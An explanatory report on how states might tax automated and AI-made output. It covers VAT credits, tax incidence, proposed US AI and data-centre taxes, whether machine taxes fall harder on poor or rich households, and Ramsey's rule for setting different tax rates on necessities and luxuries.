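# Progressive taxation of automated output: taxing machine-made luxuries and necessities differently

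## How goods are taxed, and where automated production could be taxed

Automated output means goods and services made wholly or largely by machines or software instead of human labour. Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, which may become a smaller part of the economy as machines take over more of the work. Taxing automated output is one possible response. If machines made nearly everything people buy, such a tax could apply to both necessities, such as bread, and luxuries, such as yachts. Buyers could end up paying it through higher prices, instead of the machines' owners. As a household gets richer, the share of its spending that goes to necessities falls and the share that goes to luxuries rises. Whether a state can tax luxuries without also taxing necessities depends largely on how the tax works and where in production it applies.

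Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes bring in roughly 36 percent of the total and individual income taxes 49 percent, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the research organisation RAND, gives a lower figure of about two thirds. Part of the gap may arise because Korinek and Lockwood's labour figure includes tax on retirement income. Wenger expects AI to displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with highly paid workers hit hardest. How much revenue this costs depends on whether displaced workers find other work and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) disputes that labour's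 share of income has fallen and that the tax code favours capital over labour.

### A value-added tax, stage by stage

Many rich countries tax consumption through a value-added tax (VAT), which applies to sales at every stage of production and gives each business credit for the tax it paid on its own purchases. The United States has no federal VAT and relies on state sales taxes.

Firms collect a VAT at each sale, as with a loaf of bread taxed at 10 percent. A mill grows its own grain, buys nothing from other firms, and sells flour to a bakery for $1.00. The bakery sells the loaf to a shop for $3.00, and the shop sells it to a household for $4.00, all before tax. Each firm charges 10 percent tax on its sale, subtracts the tax it paid to its supplier, and sends the rest to the state.

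| Firm | Price before tax | Tax on the sale | Credit for tax on purchases | Sent to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | $1.00 | $0.10 | none | $0.10 |
| Bakery | $3.00 | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Shop | $4.00 | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.10 |

The payments add up to 40 cents, which is 10 percent of the shop's price. The household pays $4.40 and gets no credit, since it is not a business. Each firm's payment also equals 10 percent of its value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other firms.

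A 10 percent retail sales tax would raise the same 40 cents, all of it from the shop. In practice, the two taxes differ in how much revenue the state loses to evasion. If the shop keeps the sale off its books, the state loses the whole 40 cents under a sales tax, but only the last 10 cents under a VAT, provided the shop claims no credit.

The credit covers machines as well as flour. A bakery that buys a $10,000 robot oven and pays $1,000 of VAT on it subtracts the $1,000 from the VAT it owes. The bakery therefore pays no net VAT on the oven, and the oven's output is taxed only when a household buys the bread.

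Without the credits, the tax becomes a turnover tax, also known as a gross receipts tax, which piles up from one sale to the next. If each firm passes its tax on in full and adds the same value as before, the loaf costs about $4.85, of which 85 cents is tax. A single company that owned the mill, the bakery and the shop would owe only 40 cents on the same loaf, because it makes one sale. Korinek and Lockwood want taxes on AI services to exclude sales between businesses, partly to avoid this cascade.

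Because of these credits, the rate on the final sale determines the total tax under a VAT. A surcharge on an automated supplier therefore disappears at the next stage, unless the law denies the credit for it. Suppose the state decides that the mill is highly automated and taxes its flour at 20 percent instead of 10. The mill now pays 20 cents, but the bakery gets a credit of 20 cents, so it pays 10 cents instead of 20 and the total is still 40 cents.

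This lets the state put a high rate on the yacht and a zero rate on the loaf at the last sale, without tracing anything earlier in the supply chain. A zero rate differs from an exemption. A shop with a zero rate charges no tax and still claims its 30-cent credit, so the household pays $4.00 and no tax remains in the price. An exempt shop also charges no tax but loses the credit, so the 30 cents stay in its costs and probably end up in the price of the loaf.

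### A percentage of the price or a fixed amount per unit

The 10 percent in the example is an *ad valorem* rate, a percentage of the price. A state can also charge a fixed sum per loaf, litre or kilowatt-hour. Even if the two taxes raise the same revenue, different people may bear them. A charge of 40 cents per loaf is 20 percent of the price of a $2 supermarket loaf but 5 percent of the price of an $8 artisan loaf. A fixed charge is therefore largest, relative to price, on the cheapest version of a good, which is often the version that poorer households buy.

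One advantage of fixed charges is that nobody has to establish a price. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Utilities already meter that electricity, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, although separating AI-related use from other computing is much harder. A charge on metered electricity also works where a company runs software for its own use and makes no sale that a percentage tax could apply to.

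AI companies usually bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price as the price falls. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes, who observes that token prices have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens on a service that sells them for $10 per million is a 10 percent tax. If the price fell at Friedman's rate, the same tokens would sell for 5 cents a year later, and the tax would be twenty times the price. A tax set low enough to suit next year's price would raise almost nothing this year. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, avoid this problem by defining their token tax as a percentage markup, which remains the same share of the price as the price falls. A 10 percent tax on $1 of tokens, for example, is 10 cents.

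The burden of a tax depends on its base as well as its rate. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators at a rate in the low single digits. The Tax Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects that a 4 percent tax on receipts can amount to 40 percent of a firm's net income, or even 200 percent. On $100 of sales, a firm would pay $4, which is 40 percent of its profit if it makes $10 and twice its profit if it makes only $2. A 4 percent VAT would treat the same firm differently, because the firm would deduct the tax on its purchases and add the rest to its customers' bills.

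### Who sends in the money and who bears the tax

In the bread example, the household bore the whole tax, on the assumption that prices before tax did not change. In practice, they may change. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who is legally liable, from the remitter, who transfers the money, and both from the person who ends up poorer. Economists use the term *incidence* for who ends up poorer because of a tax. With an ordinary sales tax, the purchaser is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter, but neither fact determines the incidence.

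What settles it is how buyers and sellers respond to price. Pass-through is the part of a tax change that shows up in the price buyers pay. For a small tax in a competitive market it is approximately

pass-through = *S* / (*S* + *D*),

where *S* is the percentage by which sellers expand output when their price rises by 1 percent, and *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut back when the price they pay rises by 1 percent. Suppose that for bread *S* is 4.5 and *D* is 0.5. Pass-through is then 90 percent, so households bear 36 of the 40 cents. Suppose that for yachts, at least in the short run, *S* is 1 and *D* is 3. Pass-through is 25 percent, and the other three quarters of the tax fall on boatyards, meaning their owners and possibly their workers. These are invented numbers, but they show why a tax on yachts may be something other than a tax on people who buy yachts.

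Automation can shift a tax towards buyers or towards sellers. If any firm can buy another identical robot bakery at the same cost, supply is very responsive, *S* is large, and in a competitive market buyers bear nearly all of the tax. Software can lead to the opposite result. Suppose a company with no competitors sells an AI assistant that costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, and (100 − *p*) thousand people subscribe at a monthly price of *p* dollars. The company's revenue, *p*(100 − *p*), is highest at a price of $50. If the state takes 20 percent of the price, the company keeps 0.8 × *p*(100 − *p*), which is also highest at $50, so subscribers pay the same as before and the company bears the entire tax. If the state instead charges a fixed $10 per subscription, the company maximises (*p* − 10)(100 − *p*) by raising the price to $55, so subscribers bear half of the charge.

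AI services have running costs for chips and electricity, so their customers would probably bear part of even a percentage tax. Still, the example shows why Wenger's question about monopoly pricing matters. The monopolist pays the tax out of rent, the return above what an investor must earn to invest, and a tax that takes only rent gives the company no reason to raise its price.

Political claims about who bears a tax tend to omit these steps. The Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) wrote in a white paper on data-centre taxes that such a tax would fall most heavily on the "major hyperscalers", the largest cloud-computing companies. Those companies would certainly remit much of the tax, but whether they would bear it depends on how far they could raise the price of computing. Their customers, who would pay any increase, include hospitals and supermarkets as well as AI developers.

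### A progressive tax and a progressive system

A tax is progressive if it takes a larger share of income or spending from richer people. Whether a tax counts as progressive can depend on which of the two is used. Suppose, for simplicity, that a VAT equals 10 percent of spending. A household that earns $20,000 and spends all of it pays $2,000, or 10 percent of its income. A household that earns $200,000 and spends half pays $10,000, or 5 percent of its income. The tax is therefore regressive relative to income, although it is proportional to spending.

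Now suppose the state returns the $12,000 it has collected as a dividend, an equal cash payment to every person. With one person in each household, both receive $6,000. The poorer household comes out $4,000 ahead and the richer one $4,000 behind. Bread is still taxed at the same rate as yachts, but the system of taxes and transfers is now progressive. Korinek and Lockwood hold that, for consumption taxes in general, what matters is the design of the overall system and not of each tax within it.

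Another way to make the tax progressive is to tax each household's income minus its net saving, at rates that rise with its spending. This requires no list of luxuries. A third way is to tax yachts at a higher rate than bread, which works only to the extent that rich and poor households buy different things.

### Four places to tax automated production

Suppose that $1.60 of the price of the $4.00 loaf pays wages at the mill, the bakery and the shop. The other $2.40 pays for capital, such as ovens, software and buildings, including the owners' return on them. The loaf's machine share, the part of the final price that pays for capital instead of labour along the whole supply chain, is then 60 percent. A state can tax this automated production at four points.

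| Point of tax | Example | Who remits |
|---|---|---|
| The machine itself | A yearly charge on each baking robot | The bakery |
| The service it sells | A percentage of the fare in a driverless taxi | The taxi company |
| The value machines add inside a firm | A tax on the bakery's value added minus its wages | The bakery |
| The finished good | A higher VAT rate on a machine-made loaf | The shop |

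*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts proposals by what they tax and who pays. It lists employers as the payers of a robot tax, and AI companies and their business customers as the payers of token and robotaxi taxes. It includes a VAT among general reforms that matter for AI but don't mention it.

A tax on the machine itself is the easiest to picture. The Salinas bill comes close to one, since data centres run on electricity, and Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax of that kind. Economists mostly advise against taxing business inputs because such taxes discourage investment. A machine tax is also hard to vary between luxuries and necessities, because the same welding robot can work on both yachts and fishing boats, and a data centre serves thousands of industries at once. The tax adds to the cost of each product according to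 how much that product uses the machine.

Taxing the service moves the tax closer to the buyer. Korinek and Lockwood favour this for robot deliveries or AI assistants, provided the tax falls on final users. Irwin and colleagues would likewise not tax a chatbot that one business sells to another. In an example on TaxProf Blog, the tax applies to someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not to someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign. The chatbot's provider may not know which customer is which. A VAT partly solves this by charging both and letting the advertising agency claim the tax back as a business purchase. It does not help much with a freelancer who writes campaigns and love letters from the same account.

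Many machines sell no separate service. A bakery's oven makes bread that the bakery owns, so the state has to use the bakery's accounts to tax what the oven contributes. Of the bakery's $2.00 of value added, suppose 50 cents goes to wages and $1.50 to capital. A 10 percent tax on the capital part raises 15 cents. If the capital part is 60 cents at the mill and 30 cents at the shop, the same tax raises another 9 cents there, for 24 cents in all. Because each firm pays only on the value it adds, the tax does not count the same value twice. But it applies to the whole bakery rather than to a product, so it falls on wedding cakes and sliced bread alike unless someone divides the accounts between them. If a baker owns the business and takes profits instead of a salary, the tax also treats the baker's earnings from work as income from capital.

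Finally, a tax on the finished good can easily distinguish bread from yachts, because the shop knows what it is selling. But the shop does not know how the bread was made. A VAT invoice shows the supplier's price and the tax on it but does not divide that price between wages and capital, and the supplier knows no more about the mill. A rate that depended on the machine share would require every firm in the chain to report that division and pass it along.

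The proposals now in Congress apply well before that point. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax tokens, Salinas's bill would tax electricity, and Wyden's draft would tax the receipts of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take a one-time payment in stock from large AI companies. None of them sets its rate according to what households buy.

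All four remain proposals. Sanders introduced his bill in June 2026, and Casar and Salinas introduced theirs in August. Wyden's text, released in October with the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), is still a discussion draft. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress and plan a large number of AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), but the priorities it lists are electricity prices, safety testing and liability, not taxes. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax bill has a procedural advantage because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority under budget reconciliation. It would still need President Trump's signature,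 or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

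## Luxuries, necessities and who buys machine-made goods

Whether a tax on automated output falls harder on poor or rich buyers depends on what each group buys and how much of the price pays for machines. Economists have good data on what each group buys but rougher data on how much of the price pays for machines.

### Engel curves and income elasticity

An Engel curve shows how a household's spending on a good changes with its income or its total budget. The name comes from Ernst Engel, a German statistician who found in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their money on food. The income elasticity reduces the curve to one number: the percentage by which spending on the good rises when the household's budget rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. For small changes,

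percentage change in the good's budget share = (elasticity − 1) × percentage change in the budget.

Suppose bread has an elasticity of 0.4 and takes 5 percent of a household's budget. If the budget grows by 10 percent, the household spends about 4 percent more on bread, and bread's share falls to roughly 4.7 percent. Goods with an elasticity below one are necessities, and those with an elasticity above one are luxuries. Because budget shares add up to 100 percent, the elasticities weighted by those shares average exactly one, so if some goods are necessities, at least one other must be a luxury.

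Richer households spend more dollars on most necessities than poorer households do, but a smaller share of their budgets. *New Demand Economics* (2025) derives this pattern by assuming that a household first buys a fixed minimum of a good and then divides the rest of its budget. If every household needs $5,000 of food and spends a fifth of what remains on more food, a household with $20,000 spends $8,000 on it, or 40 percent, and a household with $100,000 spends $24,000, or 24 percent. In actual euro-area budgets, according to *The Inflation of Resetting Workers* (2026), the poorest fifth of households spend 33 to 40 percent on food and energy, and the richest fifth spend 17 to 22 percent. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* (2025) finds that the share of U.S. household budgets spent on carbon-intensive goods generally falls with income, while the dollar amount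 rises. A tax on a necessity can therefore collect most of its revenue from richer households and still take a larger share of poorer households' budgets.

In everyday speech, a necessity is often something people need to live, which differs from the economic sense of the word. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, estimated an income elasticity of about 1.35 for American households' spending on health care, which makes it a luxury, although the survey he used records only what patients pay themselves. Cigarettes count as a necessity even though nobody needs them, because they usually take a larger share of poor households' budgets.

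Price is also a poor guide to whether a good is a luxury or a necessity. Housing is the largest category in Hubmer's data, at 14 percent of spending, yet it is a necessity, with an elasticity of 0.46. Arts and recreation, which include many cheap tickets, are a luxury, with an elasticity of almost 2.

People also call a good a luxury when they buy it for status, but such goods make up a very small part of most budgets. Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026), in *The Innovation Engel Curve*, matched 2.1 billion American transactions to a list of the world's 100 largest luxury-goods companies. Most households spent about 0.15 percent of their budget at those companies, and the share reached about 1 percent at the very top. The paper's broader definition counts a firm as a luxury firm if the top 1 percent of spenders account for more than half of its sales. Under that definition, the top 1 percent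 spent 30 percent of their budget at luxury firms, and everyone else spent less than 1 percent. Some economists would tax status goods because one person's purchase makes others feel poorer, but that argument doesn't depend on the Engel curve.

Fang, Hannusch and Silos (2025), in *Luxuries, Necessities, and the Allocation of Time*, offer an alternative to the economists' definition. They classify activities by both the money and the time people put into them, valuing time at the person's wage. By this measure, an evening of television costs a lawyer more than it costs a cashier. This measure is probably the better guide to how well people live, but a sales tax applies only to the money they spend.

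### Three hard cases

Suppose a household that spends $20,000 a year buys a $400 smartphone and a household that spends $100,000 buys a $1,000 one. The phone takes 2 percent of the first budget and 1 percent of the second, so it is a necessity, with an elasticity a little below 0.6. In a country where only the richest fifth own a phone, it would be a luxury. The classification also depends on which goods the statistician groups with the phone. Hubmer's broad category of cars, electronics and similar goods has an elasticity of 1.17, and a government that relied on that figure would tax phones as luxuries.

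Phones became ordinary partly because they became cheap relative to wages. Machine-made goods often become cheaper in this way, but not always. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst at the investment bank Stifel who found that prices of technology goods are rising faster than wages for the first time in 65 years. One cause is that AI data centres need the same memory chips as consumer electronics.

Whether a food is a necessity or a luxury can depend on which version a household buys. Bread as a whole is a necessity, but an $8 artisan loaf may well be a luxury, and households may buy less of the $2 supermarket loaf as they get richer. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (2026) finds that poorer households buy cheaper products within each category. Those products rose fastest in price between 2021 and 2023, and statistics that track only whole categories missed much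 of the extra inflation that poorer households faced. A low tax rate on all bread would save the most money per loaf for people who buy the expensive kind, which is also less automated than the supermarket loaf.

A good can change from a luxury to a necessity, as a household robot might. If the robot costs $20,000 this year and only rich households buy one, its budget share rises with income and it is a luxury. If it costs $1,000 in ten years and every household has one, it takes 5 percent of a $20,000 budget in the year of purchase and 1 percent of a $100,000 budget. A law that listed household robots as luxuries would by then be taxing a necessity. Broad categories are much more stable than single products. In Hubmer's 2018 draft, a category's average elasticity over the whole period explains more than 95 percent of the variation in the yearly estimates. A legislature could therefore rely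 on categories such as "restaurants" for decades, but it would have to treat everything in a category alike.

### How much labour richer households buy

To explain why labour's share of American income stayed roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell, Hubmer measured how much of each household's spending ends up as wages and how much as income from capital. The part that goes to capital is the machine share of the household's basket.

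He began with the US government's input-output tables, which record for about 400 industries what each buys from the others, what it pays its workers and what is left over. That gives the labour share of each industry's own value added. A good also contains the labour of suppliers, so he traced it along the whole chain:

labour share of a good = *v* × (labour share of the producer's own value added) + (1 − *v*) × (average labour share of its inputs),

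where *v* is the producer's value added as a fraction of the price.

The $4.00 loaf passes through a mill, a bakery and a shop. The mill adds $1.00 and pays 40 cents of it in wages, so flour has a labour share of 40 percent. The bakery adds $2.00 and pays 50 cents in wages, which is 25 percent of its value added, so its bread has a labour share of (2/3 × 25) + (1/3 × 40) = 30 percent. The shop adds $1.00 and pays 70 cents in wages, so the loaf on the shelf has a labour share of (1/4 × 70) + (3/4 × 30) = 40 percent. Real supply chains contain loops, since a power station buys trucks and a truck factory buys power, so Hubmer solved the equations for all goods at once.

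Counting labour across the whole supply chain avoids the common mistake of treating outsourcing as automation. If a carmaker dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, the labour share of the car industry falls even though nobody has automated anything, while the labour share of a car stays the same.

Hubmer then combined these figures with the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which American households report what they spend. The 2018 draft uses 91,894 households from 1980 to 2015 and up to 524 spending categories, each matched to a good in the input-output tables. Homeowners count as paying themselves the rent their home would fetch. Each household's labour share is the spending-weighted average across everything it buys.

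Richer households bought more labour per dollar in every decade. The labour share of the basket is 6 to 8 percentage points higher for a household at the 90th percentile of income than for one at the 10th. If sellers fully pass on a 10 percent tax on the machine share, the tax therefore takes a larger share of the poorer household's spending, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. A flat tax of this kind is modestly regressive among buyers.

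Hubmer's *Supplement to "The Race Between Preferences and Technology"* (2023) gives averages by sector for 1982 to 2012.

| Sector | Share of household spending | Income elasticity | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 14% | 0.46 | 83% |
| Utilities | 5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Food, clothing and similar manufactures | 11% | 0.44 | 44% |
| Retail services | 11% | 0.74 | 28% |
| Cars, electronics and similar manufactures | 12% | 1.17 | 34% |
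| Finance and insurance | 5% | 1.66 | 37% |
| Restaurants and hotels | 7% | 1.68 | 29% |
| Education | 2% | 1.43 | 21% |

Necessities are only loosely associated with machine production. Retail services are a necessity but employ many people, while finance is a strong luxury with a higher machine share than retail. The link between income elasticity and labour share also doesn't come from a simple divide between manufactured goods and services. It almost vanished when Hubmer sorted all consumption into just those two groups, but with 22 groups it was more than 90 percent as strong as with the full 140.

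The result holds when Hubmer leaves out any one broad sector, accounts for imports, or corrects for firms that charge high markups. Controlling for education and occupation weakens it by about a fifth, so part of the pattern may reflect educated people's tastes rather than their money. In a related study of jobs, Comin, Mestieri and a co-author find that as incomes grow, demand moves towards sectors that employ more low-skilled and high-skilled workers.

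### What the measure counts as a machine

Hubmer measures capital income as value added minus labour income, so much of it has nothing to do with automation. Housing is the clearest example, with 83 percent of its price going to capital, mostly as a return on buildings and the land under them. By this measure, a rented flat would count as one of the most automated products in the economy. A calculation from the supplement's sector averages suggests that housing alone accounts for roughly 30 percent of the difference between the top and bottom quarters of households. A tax on only equipment and software would probably be less regressive than the 6-to-8-point gap implies.

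The income left after wages also includes profits, so a drug company that charges ten times its costs has a high measured machine share even if it makes the pills by hand. Nobody knows how much of a self-employed plumber's income is a wage, either, so Hubmer divides it by a rule of thumb.

Some of the errors may instead understate the gap between rich and poor baskets. Hubmer gives all bread the same labour share, so his figures miss any extra labour that rich households buy by choosing an artisan loaf. If the expensive version of a good usually takes more work to make, the true gap is wider than he found.

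The result can even reverse depending on which machines are counted. Arvai and Mann (2024), in *Consumption Inequality in the Digital Age*, applied the same method to digital capital alone, such as computers, and found that richer households buy *more* digitally produced goods. This is compatible with Hubmer's finding because digital industries also have a high labour share. In the late 1990s, labour received 70 percent of value added in the ten industries that relied most on digital capital, mainly in computing, information, finance and management, against 50 percent elsewhere. Digital assets made up 40 percent of these industries' capital, against 9 percent elsewhere. If every dollar of capital earns the same return, digital capital receives about 12 percent of value added in the digital industries (40 percent of 30) and less than 5 percent in the others. So a tax on computing, such as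 a token tax, could fall more heavily on rich buyers, while a tax on all capital falls more heavily on poor ones.

The newest input-output table Hubmer used is from 2012, before AI systems could write, teach or give financial advice. If AI automates education and finance before cooking and cleaning, the machine share of luxuries will rise fastest, and the gap between luxuries and necessities will shrink.

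### A 10 percent tax on two households

In a hypothetical example, Household A spends $20,000 a year, $16,000 of it on necessities and $4,000 on luxuries. Household B spends $100,000 a year, $40,000 of it on necessities and $60,000 on luxuries. The machine share is 70 percent for necessities and 40 percent for luxuries. The state taxes the machine share at 10 percent, sellers pass the whole tax on to buyers, and neither household changes what it buys.

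| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine share of necessities | $11,200 | $28,000 |
| Machine share of luxuries | $1,600 | $24,000 |
| Total machine share | $12,800 | $52,000 |
| Tax at 10 percent | $1,280 | $5,200 |
| Tax as a share of spending | 6.4% | 5.2% |

B pays four times as much as A but a smaller fraction of its budget. The state could raise the same $6,480 with a 5.4 percent tax on all spending, which would cost A $1,080 and B $5,400. Under the tax on the machine share, A pays $200 more than that and B pays $200 less.

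The example exaggerates the effect. Machine income makes up 64 percent of A's basket and 52 percent of B's, a gap of 12 points, whereas Hubmer found a gap of 6 to 8 points. However, the example measures the tax only as a share of spending. If A earns $20,000 and saves nothing while B earns $150,000 and saves a third, the tax takes 6.4 percent of A's income and 3.5 percent of B's.

### When the owners pay part of the tax

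The example so far assumes that buyers bear the whole tax. If pass-through is incomplete, sellers raise prices by less than the tax, and the rest falls on the machines' owners, who are mostly well off. Suppose B owns all the capital in the example and sellers pass on only half of the tax. A then pays $640 through higher prices, or 3.2 percent of its spending. B pays $2,600 as a buyer and loses $3,240 as an owner, a total of 5.8 percent of its spending, so the tax is progressive. With these numbers, the tax takes the same share of spending from both households when pass-through is about 84 percent and is progressive below that.

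The income from automation also changes who is rich. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that differ in skill and wealth. In its optimistic scenario, automation raises productivity, investment and total consumption, yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without it. These households compete with machines for work and own too few assets to share in the gains. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect their wages but prevent the growth.

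Hubmer's result therefore does not show whether a machine tax is regressive overall, because it covers only one of two channels. The other channel may be larger where a firm has few competitors, as with a patented drug or a dominant AI model.

### Will people be the luxury?

Hubmer's pattern describes an economy in which nearly every product still takes a lot of human work to make. Two economists disagree about what will happen when many products take none. Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects richer people to spend more and more on things that other people make or do for them. Philip Trammell, of Stanford University and the research organisation Epoch, expects them to spend most of that money on new machine-made goods instead.

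How regressive the tax is depends on which goods are automated. Suppose automation raises the machine share of necessities in the example to 95 percent while that of luxuries stays at 40 percent. The 10 percent tax then takes 8.4 percent of A's spending and 6.2 percent of B's, making it more regressive than before. If the machine share of luxuries also rises to 95 percent, both households pay 9.5 percent of their spending, and the tax is in effect a flat tax on consumption.

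In *What will be scarce?*, Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects the same to happen with everything machines can make, with the savings going to what Imas calls the relational sector, where part of the value comes from knowing that a person was involved. This sector includes artists and tailors, but also nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters. Starbucks, for instance, automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

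Imas argues that relational goods are luxuries because people want them partly for their exclusivity, and the wish to have what others lack is hard to satisfy. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would have no chance to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. Human-made prints gained 44 percent in value when there was one copy instead of many, compared with 21 percent for AI-generated prints. Imas thinks this is because people regard anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies.

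These experiments show that people pay more for exclusivity and that AI weakens the effect. They do not show that the premium grows faster than income, which would make human-made goods luxuries. A poor collector and a rich one might both pay 44 percent more for a unique print. Imas told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that economists lack data on how demand responds and need surveys of what people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service. Imas's evidence on rich households is mostly the spending pattern that Hubmer documented.

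Carvalho and colleagues add some support. In their model, households eventually have enough of every mass-market product, and rich households spend the rest of their money on exclusive goods that artisans make by hand. The data fit part of this model, since firms that sell mainly to the top 1 percent hold fewer than half as many patents as other firms. But having few patents doesn't prove that a firm relies on handwork. A hotel on a private island may have no patents and still pay most of its revenue to the island's owner rather than to workers.

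Trammell agrees that human work could be a luxury. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay Trammell wrote before Imas's, illustrates this with a formula for how satisfied a person is with *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human work:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*).

Machine-made goods matter up to ten times as much as human work, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. In an economy with five units of machine-made goods and one unit of human work per person, people with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buy no human work. For the very rich, human work's share of spending approaches five sixths.

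Trammell still doubts that real economies will go this way, partly because many things besides human work are scarce. More robots will not create more natural beaches, historical artefacts or clear flight paths for private jets. Patents can also keep machine-made goods scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out that cheaper automated goods push up the prices of things in fixed supply if people spend less in total on the automated goods. If the price halves and people buy only 50 percent more, they have more money left to bid for beach houses, but if they buy three times as much, they have less.

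Human-made goods also take time to consume. Trammell thinks many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver and would not take the human-driven ride even if it were free. A wealthy person with a few free hours may skip a decent play for machine-made entertainment that is far better in every respect except that its cast is not human.

Trammell's most important argument is about new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend everything else on singers. Instead, people bought cars and smartphones, and singers' share of the economy is still close to zero. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now, because competitors kept inventing other sodas. With advanced AI, machines could invent new products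 as well as make them.

Imas replies that craftsmen declined over a long period because most households were too poor to refuse the cheaper factory product, and that this may change once basic goods cost very little. Imas's claim is also narrower than the essay's critics sometimes assume, because it allows labour's share of total income to fall as long as the relational sector remains a substantial part of the economy.

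In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objects that the essay treats two ways of getting richer as one. Comparing rich and poor people today shows what people buy when they have more money and the same products to choose from, but economic growth also brings new products. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer on average, yet the performers' share is still close to zero.

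Hubmer's figures fit Trammell's objection. Between 1982 and 2012, shifts in what Americans bought raised the labour share of consumption by 3.0 percentage points, as one would expect if labour is a luxury. Over the same years, the decline in the labour content of the average product lowered the share by 8.5 points, for a net fall of 5.5 points. No one knows whether AI will speed up this decline more than the shift in spending, though Trammell seems more likely to be right about the very long run.

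The two agree that, at any given time, richer people spend a larger share of their money on human work, which is the most important fact for a tax in the next decade or so. They disagree about which luxuries will come next, and some of the candidates fit badly into any tax on machines. A beach house, for example, earns its owner a large return on scarce land but contains hardly any automation, so reaching it would require a tax on everything except wages rather than one on robots or tokens.

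## Setting different tax rates for different goods

A state that taxes goods at the final sale can give each good its own rate, so it needs a way to choose the rates. In 1927 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how to raise a given sum from taxes on goods while making people as little worse off as possible. His answer puts the highest rates on necessities. Economists later revised it to account for who buys each good, and some have argued separately for taxing luxuries because people buy them for status.

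### Ramsey's rule

A tax usually costs buyers more than the state collects, because some of them avoid it by giving up things they wanted. Britain's window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851, applied to houses with more than six windows, so owners bricked up the extra ones. The state collected nothing on a bricked-up window, and the household lost the light. *Commodity Taxation*, a textbook chapter that recounts this case, gives an approximate formula for the loss beyond the revenue, which economists call deadweight loss:

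deadweight loss = ½ × *ε* × spending on the good × (tax rate)²,

where *ε*, the price elasticity, is the percentage by which buyers cut back when the price rises by 1 percent. Doubling the rate quadruples the loss, so several small taxes do less damage than one large one. The loss is also greater for goods that people can easily give up or replace.

To see what this means for tax rates, suppose the state adds 1 cent to the tax on a loaf, and people buy 100 loaves. Buyers lose $1. The state gains a little less, because people buy slightly fewer loaves and it no longer collects the existing tax on the missing ones. If *τ* is the tax as a share of the final price, the state gains

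1 − *τε*

dollars for every dollar that buyers lose.

Suppose a necessity has a price elasticity of 0.4, a luxury has one of 1.6, and the tax is 12.5 percent of the final price of each. A small tax increase then raises 95 cents of revenue for each dollar that buyers of the necessity lose, but only 80 cents for each dollar that buyers of the luxury lose. The state can therefore raise the tax on the necessity, cut it on the luxury, collect the same revenue and leave people better off overall. It should stop when the two figures are equal. Both are 90 cents when the tax is 25 percent on the necessity and 6.25 percent on the luxury. The best rate is thus inversely proportional to the price elasticity.

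This simple version works only if a tax on one good does not change how much people buy of another. Under Ramsey's general rule, which drops that condition, taxes should cut purchases of every good by the same proportion, leaving aside the cuts people make only because higher prices leave them poorer. In the example, purchases of both goods fall by roughly a tenth, although the price of the necessity rises by a third and that of the luxury by about 7 percent. Stiglitz, in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, quotes Ramsey's example of a tax on sugar. The tax might reduce purchases of damsons, sour plums that need a lot of sugar, even more than it reduces purchases of sugar, so the state might have to subsidise damsons.

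The rule assumes that everybody is identical and that the state cannot charge each person a fixed sum. Stiglitz points out that these assumptions are hard to reconcile. A fixed sum would cause no deadweight loss, and the main objection to it, that some people are poorer than others, does not apply if everybody is identical.

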